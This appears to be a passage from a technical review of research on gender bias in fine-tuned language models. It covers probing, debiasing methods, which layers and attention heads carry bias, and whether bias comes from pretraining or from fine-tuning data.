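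The ideal score is 50 on CrowS-Pairs, which measures a preference for stereotyped sentences, and 100 on StereoSet and on DiFair, which scores gender neutrality.

| Model | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet | DiFair | Last-layer compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 58.02 | 62.02 | 63.91 | 23.47 |
| BERT-base, dropout afterwards | 57.25 | 66.45 | 68.59 | 24.63 |
| BERT-large | 55.34 | 63.99 | 58.70 | 23.08 |
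| BERT-large, augmentation afterwards | 56.87 | 69.14 | 84.56 | 20.34 |
| BERT-large, augmentation in pretraining | 53.82 | 70.59 | 84.26 | 11.98 |

BERT-base with extra dropout improved on all three benchmarks, yet gender became slightly easier to extract. The two augmented versions of BERT-large are stronger evidence, because they score almost the same on StereoSet and DiFair but have compression of 20.34 and 11.98. Those two benchmarks alone don't show that augmentation during pretraining changed the last layer far more.

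Zakizadeh and Pilehvar call a method effective only if it reduces compression at every layer to below the original model's level and to near or below an untrained network's. By that standard, only augmentation during pretraining worked. The increase for BERT-base contradicts their statement that all the methods reduced gender encoding to some extent.

The differences in compression are also small when measured in bits. The rise in compression from 23.47 to 24.63 saves 2 bits per 1,000 gender labels. Augmentation during pretraining adds about 40 bits per 1,000 labels, far fewer than ordinary fine-tuning on occupations added in RoBERTa.

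A more basic objection to calling this hidden bias is that the probe can succeed just by detecting pronouns. Augmentation teaches a model that women can be surgeons and men can be nurses, but it doesn't train the model to confuse male and female pronouns. A model that had lost every stereotype but could still tell those pronouns apart would improve on the benchmarks and keep a high compression score, as several of these models did. To show that the stereotypes survived, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar would have needed to probe for the stereotypical gender of an occupation, as Orgad and colleagues did with their coreference models.

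Better benchmark scores are also hard to interpret. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), reviewing work on bias measures, notes that gains on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs can come with changes in a model's general language ability.

### A text generator trained to be less biased

*Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias* (Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that stereotypes survive fine-tuning. The study used Llama-3.1-8B, a decoder, which continues a text instead of only encoding it. The researchers fine-tuned the model specifically to reduce gender bias, using more than 12,000 examples adapted from bias datasets. When an encoder is trained to predict occupations, by contrast, any effect on gender is a by-product.

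The team gave the model neutral openings such as "My friend is a nurse" and collected 60 continuations for each of 14 professions. Another language model labelled each continuation as female, male or neutral. The score for a profession was:

Expressed bias = (female continuations − male continuations) / all continuations

A score of −1 means every continuation described a man. Fine-tuning moved the score for electricians from −0.90 to −0.17. A polarisation score summarises all the professions, and is high when some lean strongly female and others strongly male.

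They then used the same openings to look for gender in the layers. In each layer, they found a gender direction from pairs such as "woman" and "man" and projected the vector for the end of each opening onto it. After fine-tuning, the professions were less spread out along this direction than before, but still more spread out than along nearly all of 200 random directions. Their order stayed much the same. The professions that leaned female in the fine-tuned model's layers were still the ones for which the original model had written about women.

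To test whether the model used this information, the team removed the gender direction from every layer of the original model as it generated text. Polarisation for professions fell from 0.44 to 0.08, about the same level as after fine-tuning. The original model was therefore using this direction when it assigned genders to professions, and much of the same structure remained after fine-tuning. Bouchouchi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly controlled whether the model expressed the bias. They also found that some instructions could bring the suppressed bias back.

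The improvement carried over to some tasks better than others. Fine-tuning reduced polarisation from 0.28 to 0.08 when the model wrote short reading exercises for learners of English, but it did not reduce bias when the model wrote bedtime stories about the same professions.

Some of the fall in the polarisation score after removing the direction may have little to do with stereotypes. The team found the direction from words that are male or female by definition, so removing it probably also damaged the model's ability to represent factual gender. A model with that damage may mention gender less, and the score counts an entirely neutral set of continuations as unbiased. The result still shows that the direction affects the output, which a probe alone could not show.

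Bouchouchi and colleagues found high correlations where Cao and colleagues found weak ones, and suggest that using the same prompts for both measures explains the difference. That may be part of the reason, but the two studies also asked different questions. Cao and colleagues tested whether models with more biased representations produce more biased output. Bouchouchi and colleagues tested whether, within one model, the professions most associated with women in the layers are also the most associated with women in the text. Their correlation uses only the order of the professions, so it can stay high after fine-tuning even if the model's overall bias has fallen sharply.

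A larger comparison suggests that fine-tuning often changes the representations and the output together. In *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three decoders on harmless and harmful data, then blended the resulting models in steps to get a series from safe to harmful. Fine-tuning can rearrange the whole vector space, so to make vectors from different models comparable, they described each sentence by its similarity to 1,000 fixed reference sentences. They then measured whether sentences about a social group had moved closer to positive or negative descriptions.

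This shift correlated with the change in output bias in 15 of 18 combinations of model, benchmark and fine-tuning method, with correlations of up to 0.84 in absolute value. It was generally weaker for the smallest model, Gemma, and for fine-tuning that updates only a small set of added weights. The study covers many social groups, measures general hostility or favour rather than links between gender and occupations, and examines only the last layer.

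The two findings are compatible. Jeliński and colleagues compared models across a wide range of harmfulness, where a large change in the training data is likely to affect everything. Bouchouchi and colleagues examined what remained after training aimed at one behaviour, and also found that the gender structure in the layers had weakened. Neither result supports the extreme claim that fine-tuning changes only the output. Jeliński and colleagues also warn that a small shift in the representations means only that their method detected no change, not that the model is safe.

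### Does encoded gender matter if the model ignores it?

The main objection to this position is that encoded information is harmless unless something uses it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) measured how much task-irrelevant information a model can encode. They trained older sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. A probe still predicted the tense of other sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for an encoder trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

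Most of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the encoders started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started one of the encoders with random word vectors and trained it on the ordinary data, the probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%; chance accuracy was 50%. Gender information in an occupation classifier could likewise be left over from pretraining.

One intervention that can test whether a model uses a property is to remove it, as *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), the method's developers concluded that how well a probe can extract a property is not correlated with how much it matters for the task. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out four conditions for saying that a model uses a property:

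- A probe can find the property in the representations.
- The model performs worse once researchers remove it.
- Removing the same amount of random information does less damage.
- Giving the model the correct values of the property restores most of its performance.

The relevant change for gender bias is in the gaps between women and men, because a classifier could stop using gender without losing accuracy. The third condition matters because deleting any direction may disturb the vectors enough to change the predictions.

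The evidence for occupation classifiers favours the objection. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, deleting the gender direction from a fine-tuned BERT barely reduced the TPR gaps, whereas removing a gender direction from Llama eliminated most of the bias. The texts may explain the difference. "My friend is a nurse" contains no clue to gender except the profession, so the model has to rely on its associations with that profession. Biographies of men and women differ in wording in many ways, and these differences can affect the predictions even after gender in general has become hard to extract.

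But the retraining test weakens the objection, because information that one head ignores can still affect the next. Orgad and colleagues warn that developers may reuse someone else's debiased encoder for another task. A recruitment firm might also add a new occupation to its classifier and retrain the head on the CVs it has. If most of the nurses' CVs are from women, retraining could bring back much of the bias that subsampling had removed, even though the encoder hasn't changed.

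It is less clear whether the returning bias depends on the gender information that probes measure. The new head could instead rely on differences in wording within occupations. To test this, researchers could delete the gender direction from an encoder fine-tuned on subsampled data, then train the new head on the original biographies. If the TPR gaps stayed small, the encoded gender information would explain why the bias had returned. If they grew as before, compression would at most indicate a risk that bias could return, and removing gender from the encoder would not prevent it.

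## Which layers and components change

The retraining tests showed that fine-tuning on altered data changes the encoder as well as the classification head, but they did not show where in the encoder the change happens. Each of BERT-base's 12 layers has 12 attention heads, which are unrelated to the classification head and each compute their own attention weights. Some researchers looking for the source of gender bias have pointed to the last layers, some have pointed to the first two, and others have found no particular location.

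### Why the upper layers change most

Fine-tuning on most tasks changes the layers nearest the output far more than those nearest the input. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) compared each layer of BERT-base before and after fine-tuning on three tasks. They calculated the similarity between every pair of 5,000 tokens in each model, then correlated the two sets of similarities. A correlation of 1 means the pairs kept the same relative similarities.

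The lowest layers barely changed on any task. After fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence follows from another, even the second-to-last layer still scored 0.84. After fine-tuning to find answers in a passage, the model stayed close to the original up to layer 7, but the higher layers diverged steeply. Fine-tuning on the grammatical links between words changed the model from layer 4 or 5 upwards. How many layers change therefore depends on the task, and none of these three tasks was predicting occupations.

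Lower layers may change less because the training signal weakens as it passes down from the output. Training measures the error at the output and passes it back one layer at a time, multiplying it at each step by how strongly that layer's output depends on its input. If every layer passed back 80% of the signal, layer 1 would receive 0.8¹¹, or about 9%, of what layer 12 receives. Merchant and colleagues suggest this explanation as a first approximation. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT (2020)* describes an extreme case: in failed training runs, the signal vanished for most layers while the top layers kept changing dramatically.

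A weaker signal doesn't necessarily produce smaller updates, because Adam, the standard training algorithm for BERT, divides each weight's signal by its recent typical size. This cancels much of the difference between layers.

Changes also accumulate across layers because each layer adds its result to the vector it receives. A vector in layer 12 therefore reflects changed weights in all 12 layers. If every layer contributed an independent change of the same size, the total change after layer 12 would be √12 (about 3.5) times the change after layer 1. The upper layers' representations would then change most even if their weights changed no more than those in lower layers.

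Two experiments show that accumulation is only part of the explanation. Merchant and colleagues froze the lower layers during training and found that updating only the last two did not significantly reduce accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another. In *Investigating Learning Dynamics of BERT Fine-Tuning*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020) took fine-tuned versions of the 24-layer BERT-large and restored one layer at a time to its pretrained weights. Restoring any layer up to layer 10 had little effect on the final representation, while restoring higher layers changed it more.

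This pattern fits the drop in gender compression in the last layers after occupation training, but a large change needn't destroy much information. Merchant and colleagues probed their models for eight linguistic properties, such as parts of speech, and most scores fell by less than 3 points. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) likewise found that fine-tuning pushes examples with different labels apart while largely preserving their original arrangement.

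The measured change also depends on the text used to test the model. Merchant and colleagues' models changed much more on text like their fine-tuning data than on ordinary Wikipedia sentences. A model fine-tuned to predict occupations from biographies may therefore look heavily altered on biographies and nearly untouched on short template sentences.

*LayerNorm (2024)* compared the weights of BERT-large before and after fine-tuning and averaged the absolute change per weight in each component. On most tasks, the output LayerNorm, which rescales each layer's vectors, had the largest average change. It has only about 2,000 weights per layer, while the matrices have millions, so it can still account for a small part of the total change.

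### Balanced and imbalanced biographies

The upper layers change during fine-tuning on any task, so these changes don't show that gender bias develops there. Leteno and colleagues tried to isolate bias by comparing models that differed only in the gender balance of their training data. They used 217,197 biographies from Bias in Bios. For the balanced version, they subsampled the more common gender in each occupation. For the imbalanced version, they kept the original proportions but discarded biographies until both versions were the same size. They fine-tuned BERT and DistilBERT, a compressed BERT with half as many layers, on each version.

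The average equalized odds difference was 0.13 for the balanced models and 0.42 for the imbalanced ones. Some of that increase may be noise, because the imbalanced data contained fewer people of the rarer gender, and a gap calculated from a handful of people is rarely close to zero. Still, the models should differ enough for a biased layer to be noticeable.

Leteno and colleagues compared the models' attention using Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For distributions P and Q, with R halfway between them:

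JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, R) + ½ KL(Q, R)

KL(P, R) = Σ P(i) log₂ [P(i) / R(i)]

Suppose an attention head processing "nurse" in one model divides its attention equally between "she" and "ward", while the same head in another model gives them 90% and 10%. R is then 70% and 30%, and the divergence is about 0.15. The divergence would be 0 if the attention were identical and 1 if the heads attended to entirely different words. The team averaged it over every token, head and biography.

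For the representations, they used singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). Two models can encode the same information along different directions, so comparing their vectors number by number would be misleading. SVCCA first finds the directions along which each model's vectors vary most, then matches the directions of one model with those of the other as closely as possible. With c dimensions and a correlation ρ for each matched pair:

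SVCCA distance = 1 − (1/c) Σ ρ

Fine-tuning the same model with different random seeds also produces different results, so the team needed to know how much variation to expect. They compared balanced models with each other, imbalanced models with each other, and balanced models with imbalanced ones, averaging over five seeds. A layer responsible for bias should differ more between the two groups than within either group.

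In all three comparisons, attention differed most in the second-to-last layer and representations differed most in the last layers. The mixed comparison gave slightly higher values, but the excess was not significant and was about the same in every layer. DistilBERT showed the same pattern. Hao and colleagues had already found that models trained with different seeds diverge most in their last layers, so random variation could hide an effect of gender balance there.

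Leteno and colleagues conclude that no specific layer encodes gender bias, but their measures could easily miss one. If two models matched perfectly along 767 of BERT's 768 dimensions and not at all along the last, which encoded gender, the SVCCA distance would be 1/768, or about 0.001. Similarly, if one head completely changed which tokens the CLS token attended to in a 72-token biography, the layer's average on the attention measure would rise by 1/(12 × 72), also about 0.001.

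The classification head may also account for some of the difference between 0.13 and 0.42. Leteno and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison of layers, and Orgad and colleagues made predictions much fairer by training only the head on balanced data, without changing the representations beneath it.

### Looking at individual weights

A similar but finer search did find a location. In *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes*, Lutz, Strohmaier and colleagues (2024) trained BERT models to fill in missing words in Wikipedia sentences that each contained a gendered word and a stereotyped term, such as "programming". They trained some models on a version of the text with genders swapped so that every sentence fitted the stereotype, and others on a version in which every sentence contradicted it. On a WEAT of art and science words, the effect size was 0.93 for the first group and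 −0.75 for the second.

The team then pruned each model, repeatedly removing the weights closest to zero, and compared which weights survived. Fewer than 0.5% differed between the two kinds of model. These were mostly in the last layers, especially in the matrix that combines the outputs of a layer's attention heads. Moving these weights towards their values in the opposite model shifted the bias in that direction. Editing the same number of randomly chosen weights had little or no effect.

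Unlike Leteno and colleagues' comparison of layers, the experiment provides causal evidence from an encoder. But the contrast between the datasets was extreme, since every relevant sentence had the opposite gender in the other dataset, and the training task directly rewarded learning those associations. The concentration in the last layers may also be unrelated to gender, because those layers change most in any case and two models trained on different topics might differ there too. Editing randomly chosen weights from only the last layers would be a useful control.

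Lutz and colleagues also tried pruning whole attention heads, but found no difference between the two kinds of model. They suspect that a whole head is too coarse a unit to capture the difference.

### Silencing attention heads

Leteno and colleagues searched for the source of bias in occupation models by disabling whole attention heads. After fine-tuning, they set the attention weights of each of the 12 heads to zero in turn and measured the equalized odds difference for each occupation. If a head contributed to bias, disabling it should make the predictions fairer.

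Some attention heads affected gender bias, depending on the occupation. When researchers fine-tuned the model again, those heads no longer had the same effects, so finding apparently biased heads in one fine-tuned model gives a developer no reason to remove the same heads from another.

The test also can't identify a single head or show which layer mattered. When the researchers silenced head 3, they silenced it in every layer at once, which removed 12 of BERT's 144 heads. Heads with the same number in different layers have no special connection, so one biased head could be hidden among 11 others that have no effect or the opposite effect.

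For each occupation, the team calculated the difference between the highest and lowest equalized odds scores across the 12 tests. This difference was largest for rare occupations with a strong gender imbalance, and larger in BERT than in DistilBERT. They conclude that heads in BERT specialise more in these cases, and recommend DistilBERT for such data.

Much of this pattern could come from small sample sizes. Paralegals make up 0.44% of the biographies, and about 16% of them are men. That is roughly 150 men, with about 45 in a 30% test set, or fewer after the cuts. Misclassifying one more man would lower the men's true positive rate by at least 2 percentage points, so a head could look important for this occupation even if silencing it changed only a few predictions.

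### Early neurons and late attention heads

Most studies that intervene on single components use GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that continues text. Jeoung and Diesner (2022), in *What Changed?*, used it to study fine-tuning for detecting toxic comments, with and without earlier debiasing. Their method, causal mediation analysis, tests how much of a change in the output passes through one component:

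1. Give the model "The engineer said that" and record the odds of "she" against "he".
2. Give it "The woman said that" and record the value of one neuron, a single unit in a layer's neural network.
3. Run the first sentence again with that neuron set to its value from the second sentence, and measure how far the odds move.

The shift in step 3 is the neuron's indirect effect. The total effect comes from replacing the whole word:

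Total effect = (odds of "she" after "woman" / odds of "she" after "engineer") − 1

The neurons with the largest indirect effects were in the first two layers, counting the word vectors as a layer, and their effects also changed most after fine-tuning. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that the upper layers change most, because these neurons already had the largest effects before fine-tuning. The total effect then fell by 96%, from 2.865 to 0.122. If every neuron's effect had shrunk by 96%, the largest drops would still have been in the first two layers, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning changed these neurons disproportionately.

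Jeoung and Diesner interpret the drop as a reduction in bias. A total effect of 0.122 means that replacing an occupation with a word such as "woman" increased the odds of the matching pronoun by only 12% on average. The increase should be much larger in a model that can predict pronouns well, even if it has no occupational stereotypes. Fine-tuning for toxicity probably damaged this ability, so the drop is weak evidence of reduced bias.

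In *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) used three methods to search the same model for components that affect which pronoun it predicts after phrases such as "The nurse said that". Most of the attention heads they found were in the last four layers, and five heads ranked in the top ten for all three methods.

They then fine-tuned different parts of the model on about 26,000 sentences with equal numbers of male and female pronouns. The bias scores in the table are the share of cases in which the model preferred the stereotypical version, so 0.50 is neutral. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

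| Part fine-tuned | Professions | WinoBias | CrowS-Pairs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 23.69 |
| Whole model | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 34.16 |
| All attention layers | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 28.22 |
| Last four attention layers | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 26.67 |
| Ten random heads | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 27.72 |
| Ten heads chosen by the team's own method | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 27.84 |

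Training only the last four attention layers reduced bias most on the profession sentences. On WinoBias, it reduced bias about as much as training the whole model, with much less damage to general performance. It did not improve results on CrowS-Pairs, where training the selected heads worked best. All the improvements were small, and training ten random heads worked as well as training the selected ones on WinoBias. The late layers are therefore a good place to intervene for one kind of test, but the evidence doesn't show that gender bias in general is located there.

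The two GPT-2 studies can both be right, because they looked at different stages of one process. The early neurons process the word "nurse" and can attach an association with women to it. The model predicts the pronoun at the end of the sentence, so later attention heads must carry the association there, as Chintam and colleagues suggest. Replacing "engineer" with "woman" affects the layers that first process the word. Chintam and colleagues intervened only at the final position, and two of their three methods considered only attention heads. Both choices favour components that deliver information late. Their third method could also select other components, and its selection included word vectors and layers' neural networks.

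Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, studied three models trained to follow instructions, including Llama-3.1-8B, and found that the neurons with the most influence on bias were mostly in the deepest layers. They gradually raised each neuron's activation from zero to its normal value and measured how this changed the gap between the probabilities of a stereotypical answer and an alternative. Silencing the most influential neurons reduced bias by 22% to 85%, depending on the model.

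A second method selected neurons that were active mainly on biased sentences. Silencing those neurons reduced bias by only 1% to 20%, so a neuron's activity on biased text is a poor guide to whether it causes biased answers. The scores combine seven kinds of bias, including gender, across four languages, and the study didn't compare the models before and after fine-tuning.

### Position in the sequence

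Fine-tuning can affect gender information differently at different positions within the same layer. *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow, 2024) examines two speech encoders, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, fine-tuned to transcribe speech. These models divide a recording into short frames and compute a vector for each, much as BERT does for tokens. The researchers trained probes to predict the speaker's gender at ten evenly spaced positions, from the first frame to the last.

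In the pretrained models, probes could easily extract gender at almost every position in a recording. After fine-tuning, probes in the last four layers did little better than chance in the middle of a recording but still succeeded in the first and last frames. A probe trained on the average of all the frames still worked well, so that result alone would have suggested that little had changed.

The end frames often contain silence, so the model must have moved information about the speaker there from elsewhere. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removed gender information from the middle frames to make room for linguistic information. This would fit transcription, which uses every frame to predict speech sounds but needs the silent ones less.

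The researchers also removed linearly encoded gender from each layer in turn. Early layers recovered nearly all of it from traces that the removal had missed, but the last two layers could not. The word error rate on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, rose from 2.76% to 2.77% for Wav2Vec2 and from 2.07% to 2.90% for HuBERT. The researchers call the effect slight in most cases, but HuBERT made 40% more errors, so it may have been using some of the removed information.

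The same issue arises with BERT, although the pattern could be reversed. An occupation classifier uses only the final CLS vector, so training probably reorganises that vector much more than the other tokens' vectors in the last layer. The final vector for "she" could remain clearly female while gender became harder to extract from CLS. Orgad and colleagues' compression scores describe only the CLS vector, so they can't show whether gender also became harder to extract from the rest of the layer.

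### Total change, extractable gender and effect on predictions

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different quantities. Total change is how far the representations move during fine-tuning, in any direction. The other two quantities can be written for a single gender direction in one layer, in a simplified form:

Extractable gender = d / s

Effect on a prediction = w × d

Here d is the distance between the average woman and the average man along the direction, s is the spread among people of the same gender, and w is how much the log odds of "nurse" change with movement along that direction.

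Suppose the average values for women and men in a layer are d = 2 apart along a gender direction, each group has a bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation s = 1, and the classification head gives that direction a weight of w = 0.3 when predicting "nurse". With equal numbers of women and men, the best cut-off identifies gender with 84% accuracy, and the average woman's log odds of "nurse" are 0.6 higher than the average man's. If fine-tuning doubles s but leaves d and w unchanged, accuracy falls to 69%, while the average difference in log odds remains 0.6. Retraining only the classification head changes w without changing the layer.

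These studies measured three different quantities, so a finding about one can't refute a finding about another. Merchant et al., Hao et al. and Leteno et al. measured total change, while Zakizadeh and Pilehvar used probes to measure how much gender information could be extracted. Jeoung and Diesner measured effects on the output, as did Chintam et al., and the results depended on whether they examined neurons or attention heads, and at which position.

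In newer models, internal measures of gender information do not always match its effect on the output. In *It's How You Ask (2026)*, probes on Llama-3.2-3B identified the gender of the name at the end of a message with up to 71.7% accuracy, but the name had no effect on the model's response. Gender-associated writing style, which was easiest to extract in layer 5 (98.8% accuracy), did affect the response. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation (2026)* followed a model through two stages of further training. Attention to words indicating a woman increased most in the first stage, but the model's masculine default fell markedly only in the second, which trained it to follow instructions.

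Evidence is missing on how each layer of an occupation classifier affects the TPR gaps. Researchers could test this with Hao and colleagues' method of restoring layers, by replacing one layer of an imbalanced model with the same layer from a balanced model and measuring the gaps again. A second imbalanced model would serve as a control for ordinary variation between seeds.

The important components change when researchers fine-tune the same model again, and differences in measurement don't explain this. Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, also found such changes in GPT-2 and Llama-2. They traced biased output to connections between components, mostly in a few layers. After fine-tuning on unrelated text, the models were as biased as before, but the important connections were different. These connections also changed with the wording of the test sentence.

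This supports Leteno and colleagues' more modest conclusion that developers can't assume a biased component will remain the right target after further training. Chandna and colleagues also found that disrupting the connections linked to bias made the models worse at recognising names and judging whether sentences were grammatical.

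## Inherited stereotypes or fine-tuning data as the source of biased predictions

If a fine-tuned classifier recognises male surgeons more often than female ones, the cause could be a stereotype from pretraining or a pattern in the biographies used for fine-tuning. The cause affects whether a developer should try to correct the pretrained model or the biographies.

The bias transfer hypothesis, as Steed and colleagues state it, holds that stereotypes in a pretrained model transfer to the task and cause harm there. A weaker version holds that the pretrained model mostly determines the harm. Even this version would be false if inherited stereotypes caused only a fifth of the TPR gaps, but developers would still have a reason to reduce those stereotypes. Whether pretraining contributes to the gaps at all is therefore a separate question.

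### Changing the model before fine-tuning

Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base to predict occupations from biographies with the pronouns removed. Before fine-tuning, they measured stereotypes with templates such as "She works as a nurse". For each pronoun, they calculated the same kind of association as Bartl and colleagues, then subtracted the value for "he" from the value for "she":

Pronoun ranking = ln [P(she, visible) / P(she, hidden)] − ln [P(he, visible) / P(he, hidden)]

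The TPR ratio is the fine-tuned model's true positive rate (TPR) for women in an occupation divided by its rate for men. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment. For surgeons, the ratio was about 0.77, meaning the men's rate was about 1.3 times the women's.

Across the 28 occupations, pronoun ranking and the TPR ratio correlated at 0.43. This could indicate transfer, but it could also arise because the pretraining text and the biographies describe the same society, in which most nurses are women. To separate these explanations, the team altered the model before fine-tuning and compared its results with those of ordinary RoBERTa. A correlation of 1 in the table means the occupations kept the same pattern.

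| Change before fine-tuning | Pronoun ranking, correlation with original | TPR ratios, correlation with original |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, no pretraining | −0.08 | 0.93 |
| Gaussian noise added to word vectors | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Uniform noise added to word vectors | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Gender directions subtracted, 50 times normal strength | 0.87 | 0.96 |

The changes that disturbed the stereotypes most did not disturb the predictions most, although they should have if stereotypes transferred. The model with random weights began with associations unrelated to RoBERTa's, but after fine-tuning it had almost the same pattern of TPR ratios. It also learned the task reasonably well, with 80.4% accuracy compared with 86.3% for the pretrained model.

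The biographies are therefore enough to produce the pattern without any inherited stereotypes. Inherited stereotypes could still contribute in a pretrained model, because they bias predictions in much the same direction as the biographies. The correlation also doesn't measure the size of the gaps, so it would be just as high if every gap had shrunk by half.

The last row of the table is weaker evidence than it looks. It uses SentDebias, a method that estimates gender directions from pairs of sentences and subtracts them from the model's vectors. In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) object that pronoun ranking isn't a fair test of this method. SentDebias doesn't change the model's inner layers and mostly neutralises the vectors of gendered words such as "she", so the score falls even if "nurse" is as stereotyped as before. The result for random weights doesn't have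 this problem.

### Comparing the two sources in a regression

Steed and colleagues also estimated how much each source contributes:

ln(TPR ratio) = β₀ + β₁ × pronoun ranking + β₂ × share of women + adjustments for template and model

Across all the versions of pretrained RoBERTa, the coefficient for the share of women among an occupation's biographies (β₂) was 0.633. An occupation with 10 percentage points more women therefore had a TPR ratio about 6.5% higher, since e^0.0633 ≈ 1.065. The coefficient for pronoun ranking was only −0.018. Lowering pronoun ranking by 0.3, about as much as debiasing did for nurses, went with a TPR ratio about 0.5% higher. A weaker association with women therefore went with a slightly higher ratio for women, which is the opposite of what we would expect if inherited stereotypes caused the biased predictions.

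For the unmodified model, pronoun ranking accounted for about 3% of the variation in TPR ratios, and adding the share of women raised this to 50%. The regression probably understates the role of pronoun ranking because it treats each of five templates as a separate observation. Individual templates are noisy, and noise in a predictor pulls its coefficient towards zero. The correlation of 0.43, equivalent to 18% of the variation, appears to use one average per occupation instead. The share of women in the biographies is much less noisy, and it also captures any stereotype from pretraining that follows the real division of labour.

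The team repeated the pronoun ranking after fine-tuning, but their estimate is too imprecise to support their conclusion that the biographies explained the model's new associations almost entirely. The coefficient on the original pronoun ranking was 0.046 with a standard error of 0.575, which gives a 95% interval of about −1.1 to 1.2. That interval includes both 0 (no association persisted) and 1 (every association persisted in full).

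### Toxic comments

Pretraining had a clearer influence on a second task, detecting toxic comments among almost 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Classifiers for this task often flag harmless comments that mention groups such as gay people or Muslims. Steed and colleagues compared false positive rates for 50 identity terms. To measure inherited bias, they had the pretrained model complete sentences such as "Gay people are ___" and scored how negative its 20 most likely words were.

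The two measures had a correlation of 0.59. Removing pretraining changed the pattern of false positives more than it had changed the occupation results. The correlation with the original results was 0.64 for false positives and 0.93 for occupations. In the regression for the unmodified model, a rise of 0.1 (one standard deviation) in negative sentiment was associated with an increase of about 6% in the false positive rate. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of a term's mentions that were toxic was associated with an increase of about the same size. Across all the pretrained versions, including those with added noise, the increases were 3.7% for negative sentiment and 6.3% for toxic mentions.

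The best evidence for inherited bias comes from removing every mention of the identity terms from the fine-tuning comments, so that the model can't learn from those comments that "gay" is a sign of toxicity. The old pattern of bias vanished in the model without pretraining (a correlation of 0.09) but remained almost intact in the pretrained model (0.93). The pretrained model even classified the single word "gay" as toxic after fine-tuning, so that association must have come from pretraining.

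The models without pretraining were much less accurate on this task than the pretrained ones (67.4% against 94.3%), which could make any pattern harder to see. But the same kind of model reproduced much of the pattern when the identity terms were left in, so low accuracy can't explain the whole drop. A few mentions of a term were enough for a model without pretraining to develop the usual bias against it.

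Results on the two tasks suggest that biased predictions come mainly from the fine-tuning data when it contains plenty of evidence linking a group to the label, and from pretraining associations when it contains none. Biographies contain a great deal of such evidence even without pronouns.

### Debiasing the encoder first

Tokpo and colleagues tested the hypothesis with three ways of debiasing a model before fine-tuning: SentDebias, counterfactual augmentation during pretraining, and Context-debias, which trains the model to make the vectors of words such as "nurse" perpendicular to those of gendered words. They fine-tuned BERT-large on the seven most female and seven most male occupations in Bias in Bios, using the original biographies, scrubbed ones, or a set with gender-swapped copies added. The table gives the TPR gaps.

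| BERT-large | Original biographies | Scrubbed | With swapped copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not debiased | 0.135 | 0.125 | 0.122 |
| Context-debias | 0.140 | 0.117 | 0.122 |
| Augmented pretraining | 0.132 | 0.123 | 0.116 |
| SentDebias | 0.132 | 0.132 | 0.121 |

Debiasing the encoder made almost no difference on the original biographies. Changing the biographies helped a little more, and augmenting both stages gave the lowest gap. Tokpo and colleagues describe the effect of the data as significant, but the results varied by 0.02 to 0.03 between runs, which is more than the largest improvement. ALBERT-large had similar results, with the gap falling from 0.138 to 0.115 after both stages were augmented.

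These failures are evidence against bias transfer only if the debiasing methods had removed the stereotypes, and mostly they had not. Before debiasing, a linear classifier classified words such as "engineer" and "nurse" as stereotypically male or female with 78% accuracy. Its accuracy was still 76% after SentDebias and 75% after augmented pretraining. Context-debias is the most informative case because it lowered accuracy the most, to 62%, and the TPR gap still didn't fall.

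The team also swapped the gendered words in test biographies and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. SentDebias reduced the average change from 0.051 to 0.007, so the classifier's predictions barely depended on words such as "she", but its TPR gap stayed at 0.132. Most of the gap must therefore come from other differences between men's and women's biographies, as *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* also suggested.

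Debiasing the encoder may help more when the fine-tuning data is debiased too. On a different set of toxic comments, the gap in false positive rates between comments about women and about men was 0.118 for ordinary BERT-large. Augmented pretraining alone lowered it only to 0.114. Adding swapped copies to the fine-tuning data lowered it to 0.065, and doing both lowered it to 0.038. These figures also vary by 0.02 to 0.04 between runs, so the benefit of combining the two is uncertain.

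### Why rebalancing worked in some studies and not others

If the biographies cause the bias, giving each occupation equal numbers of women and men should reduce it. Steed and colleagues did this by discarding surplus biographies, but the TPR ratios hardly changed, and their correlation with the original ratios was 0.94. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of this work with BERT-base and also found no benefit.

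Other researchers found large benefits from balancing the data. Subsampling lowered the correlation between TPR gaps and the share of women from 0.76 to 0.32 in Orgad and colleagues' RoBERTa models. Leteno and colleagues' balanced models had less than a third of the equalized odds difference of their imbalanced ones.

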